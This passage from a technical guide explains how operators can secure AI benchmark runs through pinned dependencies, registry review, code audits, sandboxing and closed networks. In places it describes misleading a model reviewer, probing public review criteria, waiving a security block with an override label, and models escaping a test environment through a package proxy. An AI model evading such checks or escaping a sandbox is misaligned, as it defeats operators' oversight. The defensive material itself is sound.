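    --exclude-newer 2026-12-01T00:00:00Z -o requirements.txt
```

A three-day delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined within hours. The attack was caught that quickly partly through luck. According to FutureSearch, it became visible because the attackers had mistakenly made the `.pth` file in 1.82.8 start new Python processes that each ran the file again, which overloaded machines. Quieter malware could go undetected for longer than three days, or than the seven days that the Handbook suggests for company mirrors.

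Delays also hold back security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends combining them with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and notes that Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. Images with Python 3.6 can't run a `pip` that supports cut-off dates, so the operator has to choose the versions with a newer tool outside the image, then install those versions inside it.

### Image digests and dataset revisions

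An image's digest is the SHA-256 hash of its manifest, a short file that contains the hashes of the image's layers and settings, so the digest covers the whole image as a commit hash covers a folder. A Dockerfile can begin with `FROM ubuntu:22.04@sha256:<digest>`, and Docker then uses the digest and ignores the tag.

On March 22, the Trivy attackers used other stolen credentials to upload Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, versions the project had never released, to Docker Hub. The images stayed there for about ten hours. GitHub's advisory lists people who used `latest` during that time as affected and those who referenced an image by digest as safe.

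A digest in the first line of a Dockerfile pins the base image but not what later lines add. The matplotlib task upgrades all system packages during its build, which replaces much of what the digest had pinned. Debian and Ubuntu keep dated snapshots of their package archives so that builds can install the same versions each time, but it is often simpler to build the image once and use the digest of the result.

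Datasets on Hugging Face are Git repositories, so a commit hash can fix them too:

```python
load_dataset("OWNER/DATASET", revision="<full commit hash>")
```

For SWE-bench, pinning the dataset revision also fixes the text of `eval.sh` in each task's row. But if the row names its image by a tag, that tag can later point to a different image. Some datasets also include a loader script that runs code on the host.

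### Pinned components that fetch unpinned ones

Some people who had pinned `trivy-action` by its full commit hash still ran malicious code. Before April 9, 2025, the action loaded `setup-trivy` by a tag, according to GitHub's advisory. A tag can later point to different code, so anyone who had pinned a commit from before that date got a clean `trivy-action` that fetched the malicious `setup-trivy` if it ran during the four hours of exposure.

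Benchmarks have many build instructions that fetch inputs the commit hash does not cover. Epoch's second-stage Dockerfile starts from the first-stage image by the tag `latest`, so even an exact copy of the file can produce a different image. A pinned repository can accept any recent version of setuptools, and its installation code can download a library from a web address. Operators can find the obvious cases by searching the build files for `FROM`, `git clone`, `curl`, `wget`, `apt-get` and `pip install`. To find the rest, they can download every known input in advance and repeat the build without a network connection. A step that fails has probably tried to fetch an input they missed, though a build script may instead continue without the file and leave out a feature.

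### Building from source or pulling an image

Pulling a prebuilt image by digest fixes the system packages, Python, the dependencies and the build tools. It is also fast; Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified in about an hour on a single machine with its optimised images. But the digest only identifies the image the publisher built, so if that build installed a malicious dependency, everyone who pulls the image gets it too.

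LiteLLM's history in 2026 shows how much users' security depends on the publisher. After an attack in March, the company told users of its official Docker image that they were safe because the image used pinned dependencies. It then moved to short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its images. FutureSearch had argued that PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that accepts uploads only from a designated workflow, would have prevented the attack.

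LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a key that a developer accidentally published in May and the company never revoked. The attacker used the key to obtain a GitHub token with an owner's rights, redirected the release program to a malicious repository, and used two engineers' stolen tokens to start and approve the release.

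The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, a figure from the security company Wiz. The images stayed up longer, until 14:20 UTC, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` among the tags that pointed to them. Operators who had switched to the official image after March and pulled it by one of these tags that day got the malware with a valid signature, while those who used an older digest did not get it.

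Building from source would have avoided the malicious releases in March. GitHub's advisory lists Trivy programs built from source as unaffected, as LiteLLM's report does for installs from its repository. The malicious code in October also came from a different repository. These cases are good evidence that public source code is harder to corrupt unnoticed than a published package, at least in large projects. Building from source has its own risks, because it runs installation code on the operator's machine and takes in every floating input in the table above.

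The best arrangement for most operators is to build the image once from fixed inputs, on a machine without valuable keys, then store it in a private registry and use it by digest from then on. This may be too much work for a benchmark with thousands of images, in which case the operator can pull the publisher's images by digest, build a few of the same tasks independently, and compare file listings. Differences in the project's own source folder are the most suspicious, because the commit hash should have made those files identical, while differences among the dependencies may only reflect the date of the build.

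### What freezing costs

Frozen software keeps its known vulnerabilities. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin a safe version such as 1.82.6. Dholakia and Jaffer later announced in *Security Update* that a flaw in the way LiteLLM's proxy checks API keys let attackers insert commands into its database queries (SQL injection). The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so anyone who followed the March advice and never updated was running a vulnerable proxy.

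The risk of pinning old software depends on where it runs. An attacker gains little by exploiting an old version of Django in a container with no keys and no network access, and updating it would change the task. A model proxy or harness on the host holds API keys and isn't part of what the benchmark measures, so the operator should update it regularly, reviewing the changes in each new lockfile before replacing the old one.

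Pinned versions can also disappear. Epoch's engineer couldn't build 4 of the 2,294 SWE-bench images for ordinary Intel and AMD processors, and expected such failures to become more common as the tasks age. During the March quarantine, PyPI blocked every version of LiteLLM, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), so even operators who had pinned a safe version could not install it. After the Trivy attack, the maintainers could not recreate the original `trivy-action` tags because GitHub had come to treat them as permanent releases.

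Operators therefore need to keep their own copies of the package files and images, as well as the hashes. `pip` can install from a folder of saved wheels with `--no-index --find-links wheels/`, and hash checking works as usual.

When an operator has to change a task's environment, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, since a new dependency can break a test unrelated to the model's patch. The operator can check for this quickly by running the specified tests on the developers' own fix in the new image. If the fix no longer passes, the new environment has changed the task.

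## Reviewing the authors and the code before running

Pins, digests and lockfiles keep a benchmark from changing, but someone still has to decide whether that version is safe. Few operators know the people who wrote it. A run often starts with a command that takes a name from a registry, such as `terminal-bench/terminal-bench-3`, and downloads whatever the name points to, so the operator agrees to execute strangers' code because the registry lists it.

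### How the risk adds up over many authors

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work in a command-line terminal, lists 85 authors in its citation for version 2.1 and credits version 3.0 to more than 100 task contributors and reviewers. Many were volunteers. Under the early rules in Terminal-Bench's *Contributing*, six points made someone eligible for co-authorship of the paper, and an accepted task earned two.

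As an illustration, suppose that 100 independent authors supply a benchmark's code, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095
```

or about 9.5% a year. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.01% per author the total is about 1%, and with 1% it is about 63%.

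The calculation also treats the authors as separate. If all their tasks are in one repository, an attacker who steals a single maintainer's account may be able to change every task. On the other hand, an attacker who steals an author's account in June can't alter a version that the operator pinned in May. The 9.5% therefore applies to an operator who keeps taking updates from all 100 authors without reviewing them.

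### The Inspect Evals Register

Inspect Evals, the collection of evaluations for AISI's Inspect framework, used to keep its evaluations in one repository and review every contribution to it. The project started in May 2024 and grew to more than 120 evaluations. According to its *About the Register*, it stopped accepting new evaluation code on May 8, 2026. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short settings file, `eval.yaml`, with the repository's address and a commit hash.

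The project gives two reasons for the change. Evaluations in a single package have to share dependencies, so pinning versions for one can conflict with another. Thorough quality reviews also took so much effort that they discouraged contributors. Under the new system, users install each evaluation separately, and most quality checks inform them instead of blocking a submission.

The register also has a security advantage. A malicious change to a shared package can reach all its users with the next release, whereas an author in the register can endanger only the people who run that author's evaluation, and only after the pin changes. The drawback is that fewer people have examined the code. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still says the project prefers evaluations from major AI labs, credible academic groups and well-known safety organisations, and generally doesn't accept an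 individual's unpublished design. The register recommends the project's general guidelines but doesn't require authors to follow them.

The original package has become harder to change. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) accepts pull requests only from contributors the maintainers have already approved, but still invites readers to list their own evaluations in the register. The maintainers now work for Generality Labs, a London nonprofit.

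Each listed evaluation has a page with commands to clone the repository at the pinned commit, install it with `uv sync` and start it with `inspect eval`. The install runs the author's build code, and `inspect eval` imports the author's Python file. By default, both happen on the host, where the model API keys usually are.

#### What the automatic checks cover

According to the user guide from Inspect Evals, every submission has to pass five automatic checks, which nobody can override:

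| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| size | the pull request adds at most 10 entries |
| format | `eval.yaml` has all required fields, with valid values |
| repository | the address leads to a public GitHub repository |
| commit | the hash has all 40 digits and exists on the remote |
| duplicates | the evaluation and its tasks don't reuse existing names |

None of these checks examines what the code does. The guide also doesn't mention testing whether the pinned commit is on a branch. If the commit check only confirms that the commit exists, an impostor commit from a fork could pass, so operators should run `git branch -r --contains` on the pinned hash themselves.

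*About the Register* also requires authors to pin external files such as datasets. The guide describes no check for this, so operators have to check the pinning themselves.

#### What Claude reviews and who can overrule it

Claude, Anthropic's model, reviews submissions that add an entry or change the repository address, the commit, a task's name or path, or the description. It checks that the tasks exist and look runnable, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for cryptocurrency mining, credential theft, arbitrary shell execution, and model-written code running in Inspect's `local` sandbox, which gives no isolation.

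If Claude finds a security problem, a comment labelled `[REGISTER_SECURITY_BLOCK]` appears on the pull request. The author can fix the code and try again, or write `/appeal` to notify the maintainers. A maintainer can also waive the block by posting `[REGISTER_SECURITY_OVERRIDE]`. Maintainers need this option because evaluations of hacking skills legitimately contain code that looks malicious. The final entry doesn't show whether a block was waived, so it is worth searching the pull request discussion for the block label before a first run.

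Changes to an evaluation's list of maintainers don't trigger Claude's review. The register's reviewers ask the people on this list to acknowledge later changes, so a human reviewer should check who is being added.

#### Who vouches for a new pin

When an author releases a new version, someone has to update the commit hash in the register. According to the guide, the update shows users that "you have vouched for the eval at that particular commit", where "you" is whoever proposes the change, who may well be the author. The register notifies the listed maintainers before merging, and Claude reviews the new version, but nobody at Inspect Evals promises that the code is safe.

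The results shown with an entry may also come from older code. Each set of results lists the commit that produced it, and the guide asks authors to consider new runs only if an update changes the evaluation's behavior. Operators who compare their scores with the published ones should check that they ran the same commit.

### The Terminal-Bench and Harbor registries

Terminal-Bench's developers, who also built Harbor, have moved from a reviewed list of benchmarks to self-service publishing. Terminal-Bench's *Registry* documents the older system, in which a file called `registry.json` lists each dataset with its repository address, branch and commit hash. Adding a dataset requires a pull request. The program reads this file from the repository's main branch by default, so a maintainer can change which commit a version number such as `1.0.0` refers to.

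Harbor's registry at first also pointed to public Git repositories (Harbor, *Registering Datasets*). On March 27, 2026, Harbor (2026) announced a registry to which users upload tasks themselves. Every upload receives a SHA-256 digest and a revision number, and can have tags. A dataset lists its tasks by digest, so pinning a dataset version also pins the contents of every task in it. However, a Dockerfile inside a task can still download something unpinned.

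Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* describes no review before publication. Anyone with a GitHub account can sign in and publish under an organisation they own, and Harbor creates the organisation if it doesn't exist yet. A familiar name before the slash in a dataset's name is therefore weak evidence of who published it. The benchmark's own website is a better place to find the correct name.

The tag `latest` also moves to each new release. Terminal-Bench (2026) marks Terminal-Bench 3.0 as an alpha version whose tasks will change for months, and recommends that model developers cite a version tag. But the command on the same page, `harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench-3`, doesn't include one. An operator can add a tag, as in `@v1.0`, and record the digests of the downloaded tasks.

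Terminal-Bench 3.0 puts tasks through a demanding review before they reach the registry. According to Terminal-Bench's call for contributions, contributors first get approval for an idea, then submit the task as a pull request. Turing, a company that sponsors the benchmark, reports that contributors also document their professional experience. A model and human reviewers assess the proposal. The finished task goes through automated checks, an assessment by an agent and trial runs, including one in which an agent tries to cheat.

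This process mainly checks whether tasks are realistic, clear and hard to cheat. The announcement mentions "static checks" but doesn't specify whether they look for harmful code. A related project, Terminal-Bench-Science, reviews proposals for scientific rigor, authenticity and scope, according to Terminal-Bench. Reviewers who read a task closely for these reasons might notice malware, but even their main job is hard. Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed 26 tasks from version 2.0 to fix bugs, adjust time and resource limits or make cheating harder.

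| | Inspect Evals Register | Older Terminal-Bench registry | Harbor registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry fixes | a commit in the author's repository | a commit, through a list that can change | task contents, by digest |
| Who can add one | anyone whose submission passes review | anyone whose pull request the maintainers accept | anyone with a GitHub account |
| Security review | Claude, with four criteria | none described | none described |
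| Default version | the pinned commit | the version the operator names | `latest` |

### An audit in eight parts

Inspect Evals' instructions for a fuller audit are written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but a person can follow them too. SkillsMP, a marketplace for agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job), hosts a copy of them called *Security Audit*. Someone could have altered the copy, so an operator should read it before giving it to an agent.

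The auditor reads the repository without running it. For a GitHub repository, the instructions use the newest commit, which is the wrong one for a pinned benchmark. The operator should first confirm that the pinned commit belongs to the project, then replace `HEAD` in the commands with that commit's hash. The auditor then lists all files with their sizes and notes any archives, compiled programs or large files without an obvious purpose.

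The auditor then works through eight categories and records the file and line for each finding:

| Category | What to read | Examples of serious findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code on the host | `pyproject.toml`, `setup.py`, every `__init__.py`, `conftest.py`, and modules the task imports | system commands that run on import; code from a remote source |
| 2. Sandbox settings | Dockerfiles and Compose files | added privileges; access to the host's folders or to Docker |
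| 3. Downloads | web addresses, dataset names and loading code | files from Google Drive, Dropbox or a personal website |
| 4. The agent's tools and prompts | tool code, system prompts and task instructions | tools that run the model's commands on the host |
| 5. Resource use | limits on memory, processors, time and messages | rarely serious alone |
| 6. Credentials | keys in files, code that reads environment variables, outgoing requests | a real key in the repository |
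| 7. Origin | age, contributors, activity and signatures | none; this only affects how closely to read |
| 8. Validity | broken scoring or false claims about the data | outside the security audit, but worth noting |

The second and fourth categories belong together because instructions to steal a password are normal in a hacking evaluation if the password and the agent are both inside a secure container, but dangerous if the container can reach the host. The audit also checks for impossible tasks, such as finding an API key that nobody has planted, because an agent that finds nothing inside the container may start looking outside it.

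Every report has to answer three questions, with evidence:

1. Does the evaluation run outright malicious code?
2. Does it fetch files whose contents nobody controls, including files from a branch that can change?
3. Can the agent reach the host, or run unsafe commands without an adequate sandbox?

An evaluation is unsafe if any of the three answers is "yes" or if there is any high-severity finding. If all three answers are "no" and all findings are low, the verdict is "safe" or "safe with caveats". The instructions don't cover an evaluation with three "no" answers and a medium finding, although medium findings, such as dependencies without fixed versions, are common. A sensible way to fill the gap is to withhold approval until the operator has fixed each medium finding or written down why it is acceptable.

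Under the rules, any added container privilege counts as high severity, so SWE-bench's harness, which gives every container `SYS_ADMIN`, would fail. Failing only means that the operator shouldn't run the code unchanged. The Django tasks have no stated need for that privilege, so the operator could reasonably remove it and repeat the tests.

### Auditing a small invented repository

`ledger-bench` is an invented evaluation in which a model converts account books to JSON, a common data format. Its main file contains this code, with the imports from Inspect left out:

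```python
import subprocess

@scorer(metrics=[accuracy()])
def valid_json():
    async def score(state, target):
        check = subprocess.run(state.metadata["check"], shell=True,
                               input=state.output.completion, text=True)
        return Score(value=CORRECT if check.returncode == 0 else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def ledger():
    return Task(
        dataset=hf_dataset("example-lab/ledger", split="test",
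            sample_fields=FieldSpec(input="question", metadata=["check"])),
        solver=[use_tools(bash()), generate()],
        scorer=valid_json(),
        sandbox=("docker", "compose.yaml"),
    )
```

The dataset's `check` column contains the same command in every row, `python3 -m json.tool`, which tests whether the model's answer is valid JSON. The Compose file starts a container from an official Python image, without network access or a memory limit. The project depends on `inspect_ai` and `pandas>=2.0` and has no lockfile. One person wrote it over three months and did not sign the commits.

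The agent's shell commands run inside the sandbox container, but the scorer takes a command from the dataset and runs it on the host with `subprocess.run`. Anyone who can edit a row of the dataset on Hugging Face can therefore run a command on the operator's machine.

| Category | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the scorer runs commands from a remote dataset on the host | high |
| 1 | two dependencies without fixed versions | medium |
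| 2 | no memory limit | low |
| 3 | dataset without a fixed revision | medium |
| 4 | shell tool, confined to the container | none |
| 5 | no limit on the number of messages | low |
| 6 | no keys or outgoing requests | none |
| 7 | new project, single author, unsigned commits | for information |
| 8 | the check accepts any valid JSON, even with wrong figures | outside the audit |

The answer to the first question is no, because the present commands are harmless. The answer to the second is yes, because the dataset can change. The answer to the third is no for the present rows, because the model's answer goes only to a program that parses it, but a row with the command `sh` would execute that answer on the host. The evaluation is unsafe to run as it stands.

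Two changes correct the main faults. The dataset needs `revision="<full commit hash>"`, and the scorer can run its check in the container:

```python
check = await sandbox().exec(["sh", "-c", state.metadata["check"]],
                             input=state.output.completion)
return Score(value=CORRECT if check.success else INCORRECT)
```

This leaves the dependencies as the only medium finding, and the instructions have no verdict for that case. Once the operator adds a lockfile and installs from it, only low findings remain and the evaluation is safe with caveats. The author should still fix the scoring, because a model could pass every task by answering `{}`.

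The example also shows a gap in the audit's search commands. The search for downloads matches text that starts with `http`, but `hf_dataset` takes a short name, so an auditor should also search for `hf_dataset` and `load_dataset`. The search for dangerous functions covers only `.py` files, so it would miss a build hook in a file such as `BUILD.md`.

### Commands in data and code that nobody can read

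Reviewers often focus on source code and skip the dataset, even when it contains commands. The audit instructions list this as a common mistake and advise noting rows that contain commands as a risk, even if there are too many to read. SWE-bench, for example, has 2,294 rows, each with its own `eval.sh`.

Many datasets repeat the same commands, so an operator can count how often each one appears and read the rare ones first. The following program does this for the invented dataset. It should run in a container without keys, in case the dataset has a loader script.

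```python
from collections import Counter
from datasets import load_dataset

rows = load_dataset("example-lab/ledger", split="test",
                    revision="<full commit hash>")
for command, count in Counter(r["check"] for r in rows).most_common():
    print(count, command)
```

If 499 rows have the same command and one has a different command, the exception appears on the last line. For SWE-bench, the operator would first have to replace the parts that are expected to differ, such as commit hashes and test names. This method finds unusual commands but not a harmful one that every row shares, so the operator also needs to read the most common command. It also doesn't check the task text, which may lead an agent to write unsafe code even if the text contains no commands.

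Reviewers can't tell what some files do by reading them, including compiled programs, encoded text and pickles. Loading a pickle, Python's format for saved objects, can execute code. Generated code is readable, but there may be far too much of it to read. Inspect Evals requires a person to review and test model-written code before submitting it to the project's own repository, but the register's guide has no such rule for code in authors' repositories.

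The audit report has a section for files that nobody examined. Without it, readers could assume that the auditor read everything. If an unreadable file runs on the host, the operator should either ask the author for its source and a way to rebuild it, or not run the benchmark. The same file may be an acceptable risk inside a container with no keys or network access.

### How much scanners and models find

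The best figures on automated review come from agent skills, which, like benchmark tasks, combine code with written instructions. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills that they presumed harmless. They had a model generate 3,214 of the malicious skills and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked.

| Tool | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
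|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with a model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |
| GuardDog, made for software packages | 15.4% | 49 |

Tools that had a model read the whole skill did much better than most of those that looked for known patterns, but even the best one flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills. If 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious, the Sentry scanner would, at these rates, detect about 98 of the 100 and raise some 2,300 false alarms, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. A reviewer who has to dismiss that many warnings may stop reading them carefully.

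False alarms could be even more common with benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has tasks called `memcached-backdoor` and `uefi-bootkit`, and a good scanner should probably flag both. Scanners may also miss real threats, because VentureBeat reports that three major skill scanners don't inspect test files, which benchmarks always run.

The detection rates depend on which malicious skills the researchers include. Guo and colleagues also collected 703 real malicious skills, most of which tried to get users to install malware. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of these, compared with 21.6% of the full set. Harmful instructions in plain language were harder to detect than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of the skills that attacked through code but 74.8% of those that used instructions.

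Results in practice could be better or worse. The model-based tools in the table used small, inexpensive models, so a leading model with more time might find more. But the skills in the test were fixed, while a real attacker can try a public scanner repeatedly and submit only what passes. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), security researchers at Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past every scanner they tried, and advised users to know their sources, pin versions and control who may add or update anything. An attacker could likewise test a submission before Claude reviews it for the Inspect Evals Register, since the review criteria are public and anyone can use Claude.

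People can include text in their code to mislead a model that reviews it, so the reviewing agent needs its own sandbox. SkillsMP's *update-rubric*, a copy of instructions for Terminal-Bench's reviewers, lists a tool that runs Claude Code in a container with the files from a pull request and has it write a summary and a list of issues. An operator can do the same, and should give the agent only the credentials it needs to reach the model.

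A model's review is most useful for finding lines that a person should read. A person can check a warning in a minute if it includes a file and line number. A review that finds no problems is weaker evidence, especially if it doesn't list the files the model opened.

### Reputation and signatures

No operator can read all the code in a large benchmark, so most also judge the authors. This is reasonable because researchers who publish under their own names would damage their careers by distributing malware, and operators can contact their universities or employers if something goes wrong.

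The skills that Guo and colleagues collected support paying attention to authors. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 malicious skills, or 81%. Anyone who distrusted those accounts after the first discovery would have avoided most of the malware without scanning any files. The benefit may not last, because attackers can open new accounts, but operators can consider an account's lack of history when deciding whether to trust it.

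Reputation is weak evidence of how well someone protects their credentials. Trivy and LiteLLM were both well-regarded projects when attackers published malicious versions in their names. A researcher can be honest and careful about science and still have an old access token on a stolen laptop. Judging by reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and many useful benchmarks come from students or small groups. The audit instructions sensibly recommend reading a new repository with a single author more closely and auditing it again whenever the version changes, without treating it as unsafe in itself.

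Signatures protect against some attacks that use stolen accounts. If an author signs commits with a key kept on a hardware device, an attacker who has only the author's GitHub password can't produce a signature that an operator who knows the author's key would accept. Signatures don't help if the author is malicious or the attacker controls the system that signs. The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0, released in October after the two March versions, had a valid signature because the attacker published it through the company's own release process.

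When time is limited, the order of reading matters more than the amount. Code that runs on the host comes first and needs to be read in full: the build files, the modules that the harness imports, and the scorer. In `ledger-bench`, these total fewer than a hundred lines. The sandbox settings, which determine how much harm the remaining code can do, come next, followed by the commands in the dataset. For later versions, the operator can read just the changes since the commit they last reviewed, if they recorded its hash.

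## Confining the build and the run

No review covers every line, so operators also have to limit what the unread code can access. Many rely on the harness's sandbox for this, but it confines only the commands the model issues. The evaluation's own code often runs outside the sandbox, in the same environment as the operator's API keys.

### Evaluation code on the host

The examples in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* put the model's API key in an environment variable and start the evaluation from the same shell. Inspect imports the evaluation's Python file on the host, so any code in that file can read the key. The setting `sandbox="docker"` gives tools such as `bash()` a container to work in, but the file's own code stays on the host. This harmless evaluation prints where each part runs:

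```python
# where.py
import os, socket, subprocess
from inspect_ai.util import sandbox
from inspect_ai.solver import solver
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai import Task, task

print("import:", socket.gethostname(),
      "key visible:", "OPENAI_API_KEY" in os.environ)

@solver
def where():
    async def solve(state, generate):
        plain = subprocess.run(["hostname"], capture_output=True, text=True)
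        boxed = await sandbox().exec(["hostname"])
        print("subprocess:", plain.stdout.strip())
        print("sandbox:", boxed.stdout.strip())
        return state
    return solve

@task
def demo():
    return Task(dataset=[Sample(input="-")], solver=where(), sandbox="docker")
```

Inspect's `mockllm/model` stands in for a real model, so the test needs no paid account. Apart from Inspect's own messages, the output looks like this:

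```
$ export OPENAI_API_KEY=not-a-real-key
$ inspect eval where.py --model mockllm/model --display plain
import: laptop key visible: True
subprocess: laptop
sandbox: 5d1c0e7a92b4
```

The first line appears while Inspect loads the file, before it starts a container. `subprocess.run` then starts an ordinary program on the laptop, and only `sandbox().exec` runs its command in the container. Confusing these two calls is a common mistake, according to the audit instructions on SkillsMP. Inspect can also use Kubernetes, Proxmox or Vagrant for its sandbox, but a stronger sandbox would change only the last line of this output.

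Harbor tasks have no such Python file, so the task author's code normally runs in the container. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference agent, runs in a process outside the container, and the API key can stay outside it too. Agents such as Claude Code run inside the container, where code that the task author put in the image may be able to read any key the agent receives. If an operator passes `--agent path.to.agent:SomeAgent`, Harbor also imports that agent's Python code on the host.

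For Inspect, the most reliable remedy is to run the whole evaluation, including Inspect itself, on a machine that holds nothing else of value. A remote sandbox service doesn't achieve this, because it moves only the model's commands to another machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own.

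| Barrier | In its favour | Against it | Settings that undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary container | starts in about a second; most benchmarks already use one | a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host | privileged mode, the Docker socket, host directories |
| hardened container: fewer privileges, no root user, or a layer such as gVisor that handles system calls itself | nearly as convenient; leaves fewer ways to attack the kernel | some tests fail without the missing privileges | the same, and any privilege added back for convenience |
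| virtual machine | an attacker who controls its kernel still has to break the virtualisation software | uses more memory and starts more slowly | shared folders, forwarded SSH logins, cloud permissions attached to the machine |

Privileged mode (`privileged: true` in a Compose file) gives a container nearly all of the administrator's powers and access to the host's devices, including its disks. Programs send commands to Docker through its socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`. Code in a container that can write to this socket effectively controls the host, as does an account in the `docker` group. Mounting the operator's home directory exposes the SSH keys and, if the mount is writable, lets the code edit startup files that the operator's shell will run later.

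Networking has similar exceptions. With `network_mode: host`, a container shares the host's network, so it can reach services that only accept connections from the same machine. A container can also reach such services through the name `host.docker.internal`. Running a database without a password on a laptop may be harmless, but not if a benchmark can connect to it.

Some convenience features of virtual machines weaken their isolation. Vagrant normally shares the project folder with the virtual machine, and a cloud machine may be able to request credentials from an internal address. Operators should disable the shared folder and create the cloud machine without any permissions.

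A virtual machine is better than a container for running the build and the harness, because both need to control Docker. In a container, they usually need privileged mode or access to the Docker socket, and either one can let code in the container take control of the host. Inside the virtual machine, each task can run in an ordinary or hardened container. For tasks in which a model attacks software, a separate virtual machine per task is worth the extra memory.

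### Installing packages and closing the network

A build needs to download packages, but while the network is open, the project's `setup.py` can send out any data it can read. The operator can avoid most of this risk by downloading everything first, then running the project's code with the network closed.

The download runs on a new virtual machine without SSH keys, cloud logins or model keys. For the Django task, the machine needs access to GitHub, PyPI, the Ubuntu archive, the Miniconda server and Docker Hub, and a firewall should block everything else. Setting the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable cannot replace the firewall, since programs can ignore it. The firewall should be outside the virtual machine, partly because Docker's traffic can bypass rules that apply to the machine's own connections.

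In the commands below, `Dockerfile.base` installs the system packages and Python, and `requirements.txt` is the hash-checked list, including the build requirements.

```
# network limited to the named sources
git clone https://github.com/OWNER/PROJECT.git source
git -C source checkout --detach <full hash>
docker build --tag bench-base --file Dockerfile.base .
docker run --rm -v "$PWD:/work" -w /work bench-base \
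    python -m pip download --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt -d wheels

# no network for the commands in this build
docker build --network none --tag bench --file Dockerfile .
```

The second Dockerfile installs from the downloaded files:

```
FROM bench-base
COPY source /testbed
COPY wheels /wheels
COPY requirements.txt /requirements.txt
RUN python -m pip install --no-index --find-links /wheels \
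        --require-hashes -r /requirements.txt \
 && python -m pip install --no-deps --no-build-isolation -e /testbed
```

During the download, Git copies files and `pip` accepts only wheels, so neither runs the project's code. The last line of the Dockerfile does run that code, but without network access. The directory that `docker run` mounts is on the disposable machine and contains no secrets. If a dependency is available only as source, the operator can download its archive without `pip` and build it in the second stage too.

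Some builds need to download files as they run. They can use a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for machines without internet access. The proxy should allow only downloads, because a site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen data. This makes GitHub a weak point in the list above, since code that carries an attacker's login could push files there. The proxy also has to withstand attacks from the code it serves. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a package proxy was the only permitted network path out of the test environment, and the models escaped through it. A proxy therefore needs prompt security updates and its own machine, with no valuable credentials and no access to the operator's other systems.

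The same conflict arises during the run if an agent needs to install something. Harbor's example of an agent installed in the container runs `apt-get` and `pip install` during setup, which fails without a network. The operator can install the agent in the image in advance. For packages that a model might reasonably want, the image can include a folder of wheels, and setting `PIP_NO_INDEX=1` and `PIP_FIND_LINKS=/wheels` makes an ordinary `pip install NAME` use it. Keeping the agent off PyPI also helps make scores valid, because the agent could otherwise download a later release of the project and copy the fix.

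### From the saved image to the results

After the build, the operator should store the image and delete the machine. It is safer to write the image to a file with `docker save`, fetch the file from outside, and push the image to a private registry from another machine. Loading and pushing an image doesn't start the programs in it. Pushing directly from the build machine is easiest, but it requires a registry password on a machine that has just run unfamiliar code. The push prints the image's digest, which the run then uses in place of a tag.

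This Compose file sets up a closed container for Inspect:

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: REGISTRY/bench@sha256:<digest>
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    init: true
    network_mode: none
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    mem_limit: 8g
    pids_limit: 512
```

Inspect sends the model's commands through Docker, so the container doesn't need a network connection to receive them. According to the instructions on SkillsMP, an evaluation's container has outbound internet access unless its Compose file sets `network_mode: none`. Tests that contact a website will fail under that setting, and the operator can identify them by running the tests on the developers' own fix. `cap_drop` removes privileges that root normally has in a container. Some software will fail without them, but the operator can check which one a test needs and add it back.

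The harness's own virtual machine still needs to reach the model. Datasets and other files can be stored on it in advance, and setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` stops the Hugging Face library from checking for newer versions. The firewall can then block all traffic except to the model's API.

Before each run, it is worth testing the closed network from inside a container, here one named `run1`:

```
docker exec run1 python3 -c \
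  'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'
```

The command should fail with a message that the network is unreachable. If the task includes other machines, such as a simulated company server, the operator has to repeat the test on each of them.

Only results should leave the machine, preferably as text or JSON. Mounting a results directory from the operator's laptop is convenient but lets the benchmark write to the laptop. Copying one named file after the run avoids this. However, `docker cp` normally copies a symbolic link as a link, so a file called `results.json` could point to an SSH key on the laptop, and a program that opens the file there would read the key. The operator should check that the copy is a regular file of a plausible size, and should never load a pickle from the run.

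### Keys for the model

A run should have its own API key, with a spending limit slightly above the expected cost and an expiry date soon after the expected end. Revoking the key won't disturb other work, and a thief can't use it for long. LiteLLM's October attack began with a key that had leaked in May and nobody had revoked. The key should also belong to a separate project, because some keys give access to files and logs that other users stored with the provider.

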